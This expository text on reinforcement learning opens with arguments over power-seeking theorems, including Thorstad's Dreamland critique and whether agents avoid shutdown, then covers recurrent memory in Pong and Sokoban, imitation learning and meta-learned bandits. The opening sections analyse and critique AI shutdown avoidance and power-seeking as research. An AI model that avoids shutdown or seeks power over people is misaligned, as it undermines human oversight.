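Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that a designer can reverse the count even with rewards on states. The designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the robot can stay in any of them, B is optimal with probability 9/12, or 3/4. Thorstad argues that either most agents really would go to Dreamland, which gives us an easy fix for the danger, or a sophisticated agent would value all the dreams about equally, which makes the number of states a poor guide to its behaviour.

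Merely imagining a million versions of "off" can't change a robot's behaviour, because a reward computed from the robot's inputs can't distinguish states that produce the same input. This answers only part of the objection, since Thorstad's designer actually builds the extra states. The second option in his dilemma seems right. Independent random rewards treat two dreams as being as different from each other as a dream is from a factory, and the goals people give to machines rarely do that.

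Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every rearrangement equal weight, while designers try to specify good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find a rearrangement that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies with the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make the person a robber, but that doesn't show they could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making the person more dangerous.

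The important question is therefore which goals training produces. Shah thought that people would probably build goal-directed agents, but he regarded this as a prediction about people, which no theorem about coherence can establish. There is some evidence for the prediction, since developers often reward outcomes, such as a won game or a program that passes its tests. A typical utility function in the last row of the table is also hard to specify, because with ten presses it is a list of 118,098 unrelated numbers. But some functions of that kind are easy to specify, since "press B, then the second button" is as short an instruction as "finish on the red screen".

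Even if an agent avoids shutdown, showing that it would take power from people requires more argument. Thorstad points out that power in Turner and colleagues' sense is just the ability to achieve goals, which an agent that wants to help people also needs. He also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

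### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs, and Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality and considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice, say A or B. Suppose each setting that leads to B can be rearranged in $n$ ways to lead to A, and no two of these rearrangements ever produce the same setting. Then, among the rearrangements of any given setting, those that lead to A outnumber those that lead to B by at least $n$ to 1.

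One of their examples is the video game *Pac-Man*, with three possible endings: a ghost kills the player, or the player reaches a cherry or an apple. Three different utilities can be assigned to these endings in six ways, and an agent that maximizes utility survives under four of them. The result doesn't require the agent to maximize anything, though. In another example, a number from 1 to 6 determines the agent's choice, and only 1 leads to the ghost, so the agent survives under five of the six settings. The result doesn't apply to an agent that goes to the ghost under every setting, because that agent is not retargetable.

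Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be easier to redirect from one outcome to another, and so will more often produce agents that seek power. This is plausible, because a method that can teach only one behaviour isn't very useful. But the result still depends on whether the settings describe full histories or only end states. If a trainer can direct the robot equally well to any of the six full histories in the one-press example, every rearrangement that turns a B into an A has a counterpart that turns an A into a B, so neither action has an advantage. A regains its advantage if the trainer can choose only among end states.

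The trained agent may also not pursue the reward at all. Turner and Tadepalli mention in a footnote that reward changes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will try to maximize reward in new situations. Turner came to regard this as a serious problem and later described his 2021 results as correct but practically irrelevant to making AI safe. The theorems are better evidence about the behaviour a reward function favours than about what a network trained on it will do.

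### Are finite MDPs the right starting point?

*How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, a LessWrong post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), questions the MDP model itself. It argues that the main benefit of a finite MDP is that an agent can store the value of each state and doesn't have to evaluate the same plan twice. But an advanced agent would have to avoid considering most plans even once, and the model doesn't explain how. The post suggests treating the whole interaction history as the state and assuming that the agent has efficient shortcuts for planning. Its author calls this a small and very disputable argument, and objects more to the assumption of finitely many states than to the Markov property.

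Commenters defended finite MDPs as a place to start. One pointed out that limits on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with an optimal one, are easier to prove there. The post's author doubted that such limits are realistic for an AGI, because no action in the real world can be fully undone. The commenter replied that it is enough if some actions can be approximately undone, and that an algorithm should at least meet these limits in worlds where mistakes are reversible. The commenter also suggested that an agent could learn to map histories to a manageable set of states, even if the resulting model is approximate.

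They also disagreed about MDPs with continuous states. The author guessed that, under some smoothness conditions, continuous MDPs are not much more powerful than finite ones. The commenter objected that continuous MDPs include POMDPs, with beliefs as states, and so can be much harder to solve. This is a good objection if "powerful" refers to the difficulty of planning.

Another commenter, who had studied why different goals favour similar behaviour, said that starting with more complex environments would have taken much more time for little benefit. The power-seeking theorems support this up to a point, since the swapping argument is easy to see with four end states and carries over to histories. But they also show that a finite MDP can hide how much the result depends on the way rewards are assigned. If a researcher makes the full history the state, as the post suggests, "a random reward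 for each state" becomes a random number for each history, and the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. If the researcher keeps the original rewards, which ignore the record of button presses, the robot still chooses A three times out of four.

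## Networks with memory playing Pong and Sokoban

The power-seeking theorems describe optimal policies, but a trained network can do only what its memory and computation allow. *Pong* and *Sokoban* are two examples of how memory affects such a network's behaviour. In a flickering version of the video game *Pong*, about half of the screens are blank, so the network has to remember where the ball was. In *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the whole board is always visible, but a network with memory may still choose different moves on the same board, depending on how much computation it has done.

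Both networks are recurrent policies. Their agent state $z_t$ is a vector of numbers that they carry from step to step:

$$z_t = f_\theta(z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid z_t).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which training adjusts, and $z_t$ is the agent state that Kar and colleagues describe, with a deterministic update. Some networks omit the last action from the update. Unlike the probabilities in a belief state, the entries of $z_t$ have no meaning fixed in advance, and training shapes them to hold whatever information helps the network earn reward.

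### Pong with half the screens missing

In *Pong*, two players hit a ball back and forth, and the final score is the difference in points, from −21 to 21. A single screen shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning that had learned to play dozens of Atari games, took the last four screens as input. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) looked through the 49 games in the original DQN work and couldn't find one that was still partially observable with four screens. They therefore made one by blanking each *Pong* screen with probability 1/2.

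A player needs at least two visible screens to work out the ball's velocity. Fewer than two are visible 31 percent of the time in a run of four screens, and about 1 percent of the time in a run of ten. Hausknecht and Stone gave one network the last ten screens and another network one screen at a time. The second network had an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent layer with learned gates that control what it keeps and discards. They trained the LSTM network on sequences of ten steps, so both networks learned from the same length of history.

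The recurrent network won by 12.1 points on average, and the network with ten screens lost by 9.9. Some units in the recurrent layer responded to events that no single screen shows, such as the ball bouncing off a wall.

*Pong* was an exception. Across ten flickering games, the recurrent network scored higher in four and lower in six. Only the differences in *Pong* and *Beam Rider* were statistically significant, and in *Beam Rider* the network without recurrence scored nearly three times as much. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence had no systematic advantage over stacking screens. Recurrence did help when conditions changed after training. After training on nine ordinary games, both networks lost much of their score when some of the screens were blanked, but the recurrent one kept a larger share at every level of blanking.

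Their network didn't receive its own past actions. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, added them by pairing each screen with an action before passing both to the LSTM. This would matter a great deal in the two-state problem, where every observation is the same, because a network that sometimes explores at random can't work out its last action from what it observes.

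### Training through time

To train a recurrent network, an algorithm has to work out how a change in the weights would have changed $z_t$. The weights affect $z_t$ directly, and they also affect it through the previous state:

$$\frac{dz_t}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial z_{t-1}}\,\frac{dz_{t-1}}{d\theta}.$$

The last factor has the same form one step earlier, so the algorithm, called backpropagation through time, works backwards through the run. The influence of an event $k$ steps ago includes a product of $k$ factors. If each factor were 0.9, an event 100 steps back would count for about 0.00003 times as much as a recent one, and the network would learn almost nothing from it. If each were 1.1, it would count for nearly 14,000 times as much, and training would become unstable. The gates of an LSTM reduce this problem but don't remove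 it.

Long sequences also take a lot of computation, so engineers usually cut the backward pass off after a fixed number of steps. Hausknecht and Stone cut it off after ten steps. They estimated that a network with ten stacked screens and a backward pass of 30 steps would have needed over 56 days of training on their hardware. If a clue at step 1 matters at step 50, a ten-step pass can't directly train the network to connect them. The network may still carry the clue that far, but only if what it learned on shorter sequences happens to extend to longer ones.

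Replay makes this harder. A DQN stores its experience (400,000 steps in Hausknecht and Stone's case) and trains on random samples from it. A recurrent network that starts training in the middle of an old episode needs a starting value for $z$. Hausknecht and Stone tried replaying whole episodes from the beginning, and also starting at a random point with $z$ set to zero. The two methods performed similarly, so they used the second, which was simpler. But a zero state in mid-game is unlike any that occurs during play. Chen, who compares the options, points out that it may keep the network from learning to rely on its memory.

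The algorithm could instead store $z$ along with the screens, but the weights keep changing, so the stored state becomes outdated. Suppose an early version of the network used a positive number for a ball moving right, and the current version uses a negative one. If the current network starts from the old state, it initially represents the ball as moving the wrong way.

Kapturowski and colleagues, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to train a network with memory on stored sequences of play, using a system called R2D2. The state stored with a sequence can be out of date by the time the network trains on it. One remedy is a burn-in period, in which the current network runs through the opening part of the sequence only to update its state, then trains on the rest. The burn-in can start from the stored state, so the two methods can be combined.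 R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games and exceeded human performance in 52 of them. It also did better in games that don't obviously need memory, possibly because recurrent training led to better internal representations of the screen.

### Choosing a kind of memory

For years, recurrent networks had a reputation for doing worse than methods designed for a particular kind of hidden-state problem. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, found that much of the gap came from details such as architecture and training settings. They compared their own carefully tuned recurrent agent with six specialised methods on 21 environments, and it learned faster and reached better final results on 18 of them. Any claim that a new kind of memory beats recurrent networks therefore depends on how well the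 recurrent networks were tuned.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, take a window of past observations as input rather than compressing the past into one vector. They learn how much weight to give each observation, so an old one can affect the present decision directly. The computation grows with the square of the window's length.

Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, separated two abilities that long tasks often require together. Memory means using an old observation now, and credit assignment means working out that an old action caused a reward now. A T-shaped maze can test them separately. In the passive version, the agent sees a colour at the start, goes down a corridor and must turn left or right at the end depending on the colour. This requires a long memory, but only the final turn decides the reward. In the active version,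 the agent must first go and find the colour, and that detour leads to a reward only much later. Transformers could remember the colour over long corridors but struggled with long-term credit assignment. This makes sense, because a better memory gives the agent better inputs without changing how the learning algorithm traces a reward back to earlier actions.

#### Learning what to keep

A window of recent observations has to reach back to the oldest one the agent needs, even if that is the only one that matters. In *Beyond Sliding Windows*, Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a fixed number of memory slots and let it choose which old observation to drop whenever a new one arrived. The agent learned this choice from rewards, as an extra action alongside its usual ones.

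In the passive maze, two slots are enough, one for the colour and one for the current observation. After a million training steps in a maze of length 16, agents with two slots solved a maze of length one million every time. Agents with a 16-step window inevitably failed in the long maze, because they saw only the window and the colour had left it long before the turn. A robot-arm task is a less one-sided test. The target position was visible for only two steps after each change, and agents with four slots did better in training than agents with a window of 50 observations.

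The agent with two slots chooses the right actions even though its value estimates are wrong. Every cell in the middle of the corridor looks the same, so the agent can't tell how far it has to go. In a short corridor with a discount factor of 0.9, the true value might be 0.73, 0.81 or 0.90, depending on the cell, and the agent uses their average, 0.81, for all three. This does no harm because the best action is the same in every cell. Majeed and Hutter's condition, which requires merged histories to have the same optimal values, would rule out merging these histories.

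Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that choosing what to drop is safe for algorithms that learn from complete returns. For temporal-difference methods, they have to assume that all histories with the same memory contents have the same value. They state that this holds for tasks that reward only reaching a goal, but their own corridor seems to violate it, since its three cells have different discounted values. Q-learning nevertheless worked in their mazes. In many tests, they also set the number of slots to the minimum needed, which a designer won't usually know.

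#### Rewarding the memory itself

Subramanian and colleagues' approximate information states, which the corridor section describes, train a summary to predict rewards and its own future. Kar and colleagues skip the predictions and train the summary for reward alone. They treat writing to memory as a random choice, just like acting. Let $m_t$ be the probability that the agent gave to the memory it wrote at step $t$, and $q_t$ the probability that it gave to the action it then took. Kar and colleagues prove that the expected return $J$ changes with the weights as follows:

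$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{t:H}\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log m_t + \nabla_\theta \log q_t\big)\Big],$$

where $R_{t:H}$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode. If an agent in the maze happens to record the colour and later turns the right way, both the recording and the turn become more likely.

In the proof, the probability of a run is a product of factors, some from the agent and the rest from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$, however complicated their dependence on history. Rewards from before step $t$ drop out too, because the choice at step $t$ can't affect them. Each remaining term involves only the previous agent state, so the algorithm doesn't need the long chain of derivatives in backpropagation through time.

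The method loses precision because a run's total reward is a noisy measure of whether one particular memory was useful, so the estimates vary a lot. The convergence proof also guarantees only that the weights approach a point where small changes no longer help, which may be far from the best policy.

Kar and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including a cheese maze with 11 states and only 7 distinct observations, a medical task with hidden toxicity and resistance to treatment, and a pole-balancing task with only velocities visible. They ran each method ten times, for a million steps per run. When each run was scored by its best point, their method had the highest median in all five tasks. This scoring favours methods whose results fluctuate, as theirs do, but their method's average learning curves were also higher. They compared it only with two versions of the predictive approach,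 so the experiment does not show how it compares with a well-tuned recurrent network.

#### Memories made of complex numbers

Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026) address the shrinking and growing factors directly in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*. Their agent state is a vector of complex numbers, which the network multiplies by a unitary matrix $U$ at each step. This rotates the vector without changing its length, so repeating this part of the update neither erases the past nor amplifies it.

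They replaced the recurrent layer of a standard agent with three versions of this idea and ran them on seven tasks. In *RockSample*, a rover uses an unreliable sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting. On the smaller of two grids, the best version earned about twice as much as the standard agent. One version did much better at controlling a simulated walker with only its velocities visible. But the complex memories did only about as well as the ordinary one in a maze with a corridor of length 75, the task that most purely tested long memory. They also made little difference in controlling a simulated running robot.

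The largest gains came in *Craftax*, a survival game in which the agent can't see its inventory, but they are also the least reliable, because Bhethanabhotla and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published results for the standard agents in that game. On the other tasks, they tuned the training settings of their own networks but kept the benchmark's settings for the standard agents. Given Ni and colleagues' findings, gains measured this way need an independent check.

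### A network that paces before it pushes

In *Sokoban*, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner can make the level unsolvable. The board shows the whole state, so Derman and Strauch's theorem applies, and some policy without memory is as good as any policy with it. But the theorem doesn't limit how much computation that policy needs to choose a move.

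Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, wanted to know whether an ordinary network could learn to plan from rewards alone, without being given a planning algorithm or a model of the game. Their network is a stack of recurrent layers whose states form a grid, like the board. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and runs them three times per move:

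$$z_t = f_\theta\big(f_\theta(f_\theta(z_{t-1}, o_t), o_t), o_t\big).$$

The network performs nine layers of computation for each move, and on the next move it can continue from where it stopped. The board already contains all the relevant facts about the past, so the network's state adds only the results of earlier computation.

Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more levels when they gave it extra thinking steps at the start, during which it received the same board again and its moves had no effect. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and found that six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percent, while more than 16 made it slightly worse. In levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, its attempts without them put the first box on a target about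 four moves too early.

On some levels, the network also gains extra time to compute by walking in a small loop and returning to the same square without touching a box. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, so a six-move loop reduces it by 0.6. Solving the level adds 10, so the loop increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than about 6 percentage points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 loops, most of which began in the first five moves.

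A loop could also be a mistake, and the network does circle aimlessly once it has made a level unsolvable. But several experiments suggest that most of the early loops are useful. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of them. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. When they retrained it with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it stood still more often, and the total time it spent looping or standing still hardly changed.

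#### Reading the plan

To see what changes during a loop, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes, which are simple models that predict a fact from a network's internal state. Their best probe uses the numbers for one square to predict which way a box will next move from there. The predictions for all squares together amount to a plan. The probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance.

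A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers changed the state by the smallest amount that made the probe predict a different move, and checked whether the network's behaviour changed to match. The second column gives the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100. The last column uses a looser standard, counting a success if any alternative worked without an obvious dead end.

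| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1) | Edits that worked | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next box was fairly easy to predict, but editing that prediction rarely changed anything. Editing the directions of the boxes had by far the strongest effect, so these directions are the best candidate for the plan the network follows. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

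The plan was less accurate at the start of a loop than at the same point in levels without one (an F1 score of 51 against 68). It then improved by 0.96 points per step during loops and 0.60 otherwise. Part of that difference may exist because a worse plan has more room to improve. The experiments that replaced loops with thinking steps don't have this weakness, so they are stronger evidence that the network uses the time to compute.

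A search algorithm compares several plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network stores such values, and it didn't need more thinking steps on levels where a standard algorithm has to search longer. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network gradually repairs a single plan rather than comparing several.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found similar plans at about the same time. Editing the plans in 200 small, hand-built levels changed the network's moves accordingly. The two projects shared an author and parts of their probe design, so neither is an independent check on the other. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then traced part of the mechanism. Certain channels of the state each stand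 for one direction, and a high value on a square means a box there will move that way. The network's weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and put negative values at obstacles.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022), Gaspard Lambrechts, Adrien Bolland and Damien Ernst trained recurrent agents on problems with hidden states and compared the agents' memories with the exact beliefs. As the agents improved, their memories contained more information about the parts of the belief that mattered for acting well, although they were not explicitly trained to apply Bayes' rule.

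### When the features are too coarse

Limited computation is one reason memory can help in an MDP. Another is the loss of state information, which Patil, Mahajan and Precup (2024) study in *On learning history-based policies for controlling Markov decision processes*. A network usually reduces the state to features before acting, and if two states get the same features, part of the state is in effect hidden from the network.

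Their example has four states. State 3 has a very large penalty, $-K$, and each action leads to one of two states with equal probability:

| State | Reward | Action 0 leads to | Action 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 or 1 | 3 or 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | $-K$ | 3 or 0 | 2 or 3 |

A third action leads from both 0 and 2 to either 1 or 3, so it doesn't help. The best policy from state 0 takes action 0 in states 0 and 1, and action 1 in state 2. Under this policy, the agent never visits state 3 and in the long run spends equal time in states 1 and 2, for an average reward of 0.

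Suppose the features don't distinguish state 0 from state 2, or state 1 from state 3. An agent without memory that starts in state 0 has to play action 0 there to be sure of avoiding state 3. It must then also play action 0 in state 2, which can lead to state 3. To be safe, it has to avoid state 2 by playing action 1 in state 1, so it earns −1 forever. An agent with memory that starts in state 0 knows that action 0 leads to state 0 or state 1, which it can tell apart by their features. It can also tell the possible next states apart after each later move of the best policy, so it always knows which state it is in and earns 0 on average.

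Patil and colleagues also argue, incorrectly, that an agent without memory will end up in state 3 whichever two-valued feature of the current state it uses. If the feature puts states 0 and 1 in one group and states 2 and 3 in another, the agent can play action 0 in the first group and action 1 in the second, which is the best policy from any start other than state 3. The example therefore shows that memory can compensate for badly chosen features, and that better features would work just as well.

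They also prove a bound on the loss from imperfect features, with the same form as the one for approximate information states in POMDPs. To test the approach, they gave an agent a recurrent layer and trained it to predict rewards and next states as well as to earn reward. On six simulated robots with fully visible states, it learned faster and earned more reward by the end than the same kind of agent without memory, on average over 50 runs. It also beat an agent that learned to make predictions but had no memory, so better predictions alone don't explain the gain.

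### Copying the last action

More history can also make an agent worse, especially when it learns by imitation. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recordings of what the expert saw and did. An expert driver's actions change slowly. If the network makes ten decisions per second and the driver switches between braking and accelerating every 20 seconds, repeating the previous action is right 199 times out of 200.

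A driving network given only the current camera image has to learn about traffic lights, but one given several images can tell whether the car was just braking and may learn to repeat that action. A network that does this performs very well on recordings, but on the road it stops at a red light and stays there when the light turns green, because its last action was to brake.

Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described this kind of failure in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). One of their examples is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that can see the light may learn to brake whenever the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the light and the braking occur together in all of them. They train a policy that can ignore different sets of inputs, then find the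 right set by asking the expert about particular situations or by letting the policy act and measuring its reward.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Chuan Wen and colleagues studied networks that are trained to imitate an expert from a history of observations and learn to copy the expert's previous action. Removing the history would stop the copying, but it would also remove useful information such as a car's speed. The researchers instead trained a second network to recover the expert's previous action from the imitator's features, and trained the imitator to make this difficult while keeping what it needed to predict the next action.

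Agents that learn from rewards, like those in *Pong* and *Sokoban*, have some protection against wrongly repeating their previous action. The previous action in their history is their own, and they lose reward if they repeat it when they shouldn't. An imitator learns only from runs in which the previous action was the expert's and was nearly always right.

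## A network trained on slot machines: learning without weight changes

The networks in *Pong* and *Sokoban* use their memory to play a game they already know. A network can also use its memory to learn a new task after training has ended and its weights are fixed. Two groups showed this in 2016 with slot machines, which researchers call bandits.

In a two-armed bandit, a player chooses between two slot machines. Each machine pays 1 with a fixed probability, its payout rate, and otherwise pays 0. The player doesn't know the rates and wants to win as often as possible. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 20,000 of these problems. For each problem, they reset the network's memory, picked two new payout rates at random between 0 and 1, and let the network pull 100 times. Before each pull, the network received its previous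 choice, the reward from that choice and the number of the pull. They then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new pairs of machines.

The frozen network still learned which machine was better. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms designed for bandits. The network did no better than chance when Wang and colleagues left the reward out of its inputs.

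### What the network has to remember

A Bayesian player starts by considering all payout rates equally likely and updates this belief after every pull. The belief about one machine's rate $\theta$ is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1},$$

with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ at the start. A win multiplies the density by $\theta$, which adds 1 to $\alpha$. A loss multiplies it by $1-\theta$, which adds 1 to $\beta$. The probability that the next pull wins is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

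Suppose the player has pulled the left machine three times, has never tried the right one, and has one pull left.

| Results on the left machine | $\alpha, \beta$ | Chance of a win on the left | Chance of a win on the right | Best last pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win, win, lose | 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Left |
| Win, lose, lose | 2, 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Right |

In both cases, the last observation is that the third pull was on the left machine and gave no reward. A memoryless policy has to treat the cases alike, so it can't make the best choice in both.

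When more pulls remain, the player also has to consider what each pull would reveal. The expected return from pulling machine $a$ is

$$Q(a \mid c) = \sum_r P(r \mid \alpha_a, \beta_a)\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a' \mid c')\Big],$$

where $c$ stands for the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for both machines, and $c'$ for their values after the new result. Suppose the left machine has won 5 times out of 9, so its chance of winning is $6/11$, or 0.545. With one pull left, the left machine is the better choice. With two pulls left and no discounting, the right machine is better, although its chance of winning is only 0.5:

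$$\text{right first: } \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{6}{11} = 1.106, \qquad \text{left first: } \tfrac{6}{11} + \tfrac{6}{11}\cdot\tfrac{7}{12} + \tfrac{5}{11}\cdot\tfrac12 = 1.091.$$

If the right machine wins, the player stays with it, and if it loses, the player goes back to the left one.

The order of wins and losses doesn't matter, so the player needs only four counts: the wins and losses on each machine. After 20 pulls there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories but only 1,771 possible sets of counts. Remembering only the last pull isn't enough. A player who stays after a win and switches after a loss wins 59 percent of pulls in the long run, averaged over all pairs of machines. A player who knows each machine's win rate wins 67 percent, and a good learner approaches this figure.

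### An unknown task as a hidden state

The payout rates are a hidden state that never changes, and the counts describe the player's belief about it. The same idea works for any MDP with unknown transition probabilities. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that adding the unknown probabilities to the state turns the problem into a POMDP.

Researchers call this a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, define its state as the visible state $s$ together with the history $h$. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown transition probabilities, the agent predicts the next state by averaging over them:

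$$P(s' \mid s, h, a) = \int p_\theta(s' \mid s, a)\, P(\theta \mid h)\, d\theta.$$

The agent's predictions change as the history grows, even though the environment's true probabilities stay the same. When the state includes the agent's belief about these probabilities, the Bellman equation holds again. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents this result using Michael Duff's 2002 formulation. The optimal policy weighs the reward from each action against the value of the information it provides.

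This doesn't contradict Derman and Strauch's theorem. In a single known bandit, the best policy always pulls the better machine and needs no memory. Memory becomes useful when one policy has to work for many bandits and the agent doesn't know which one it faces.

Solving the Bellman equation exactly is rarely practical. Counts of transitions can replace the ordered history, but *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) notes that there are still infinitely many possible counts. An exact solution does exist for a finite horizon. Guez and colleagues approximate the solution by simulation. In each simulation, their planner draws one possible set of transition probabilities from the current belief and uses it throughout. It then averages over many simulations to estimate the value of each action. In a standard maze problem, the planner earned 965 on average,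 compared with 818 for the best of the other methods.

### Why training produces a Bayesian learner

Training a network across many tasks is another way to approximate the solution. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why it works. If each training task $\theta$ comes from a distribution $P(\theta)$, training maximizes the average return over tasks:

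$$J(\pi) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{return} \mid \pi, \theta\big].$$

A Bayesian agent whose initial belief is $P(\theta)$ also maximizes $J$. A network that reaches the highest possible $J$ must therefore perform as well as the Bayesian agent.

The training data already reflect Bayes' rule, so the network doesn't need to be given it. In some training episodes, the left machine starts with win, win, lose. Machines with high payout rates produce this sequence more often than machines with low ones, so they are more common in this group. Across the group, the next pull of the left machine wins 60 percent of the time, which matches the Bayesian prediction. A network trained on these outcomes can learn the right response to the sequence without calculating a belief.

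The argument assumes that training finds the best possible policy. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives two conditions for this: the network must be flexible enough to represent the Bayesian solution, and the training algorithm must find the global optimum. In practice, researchers have to check how close a network comes to that policy.

### How close trained networks come

In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained recurrent networks on bandit problems of different sizes. They compared the networks with the Gittins index, which scores each machine using only that machine's results. Always pulling the machine with the highest score is optimal if the run never ends and the player discounts later rewards. The last column shows the average winnings of a player who knows all the payout rates.

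| Machines and pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | Trained network | Rates known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 machines, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 5 machines, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| 50 machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 | 490.2 |

The network can match or slightly beat the Gittins index in short runs because the index isn't exactly optimal when the number of pulls is fixed. But the network fell clearly behind in the largest problem. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins player, it reached that player's level, so the network could represent a better policy than reinforcement learning had found.

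Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, examined the networks' internals as well as their behaviour. They used 14 tasks of 20 steps each, ten on predicting the next observation and four with two-armed bandits. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayesian agents. The reference for the bandit tasks was again the Gittins index, which may not have been exactly optimal for such short runs.

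To compare how the two agents work internally, the researchers trained a separate network to translate one agent's memory into the other's. They checked whether the second agent, starting from the translated memory, produced the same output as the first. Translating the trained network's memory into the Bayesian agent's counts worked well, but translating in the other direction sometimes led to different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the trained network stores more information than it needs. For example, it may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently. The Bayesian agent has the same counts after both sequences, and the translator can't turn one set of counts into two different memories.

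In the bandit tasks, the researchers could often recover the counts from an untrained network's memory about as well as from a trained one's. A large random network tends to enter a different internal state after each history, so its state contains information about the counts even if the network doesn't use it. Finding the counts in a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that it learned to count. The match in behaviour is stronger evidence, but it comes from small tasks for which researchers can calculate a good reference policy.

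The learned algorithm also depends on the training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of machines whose payout rates added up to 1, so a loss on one machine was evidence in favour of the other. These networks did better than a network trained on unrelated machines when tested on new pairs of this kind, but worse when tested on unrelated machines.

In another experiment, one of ten machines always paid 5 and the other nine always paid 1. An eleventh machine paid at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which machine paid 5. With five pulls, the trained network used the eleventh machine first and then collected 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. A player who searched through the other ten machines would average 11. The network had learned to give up immediate reward for information, and its weights stayed fixed while it played.

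### Do language models learn from rewards in their input?

A language model can also improve at a task without changing its weights, because its input can include its earlier attempts. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model a numerical reward after each answer, then asked it to try again with all its earlier answers and rewards in the input. The answers improved as this record grew, even when the model assigned the rewards itself. Song and colleagues concluded that language models can do reinforcement learning this way.

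Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether the rewards cause the improvement. They reversed the rewards, replaced them with random numbers or removed them, using six models and four benchmarks. The models improved almost as much in every case, even when told to reason about the rewards. Shuffled or corrupted records of past attempts worked as well as real ones. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mostly do ordinary in-context learning, in which examples in the input improve a model's answers.

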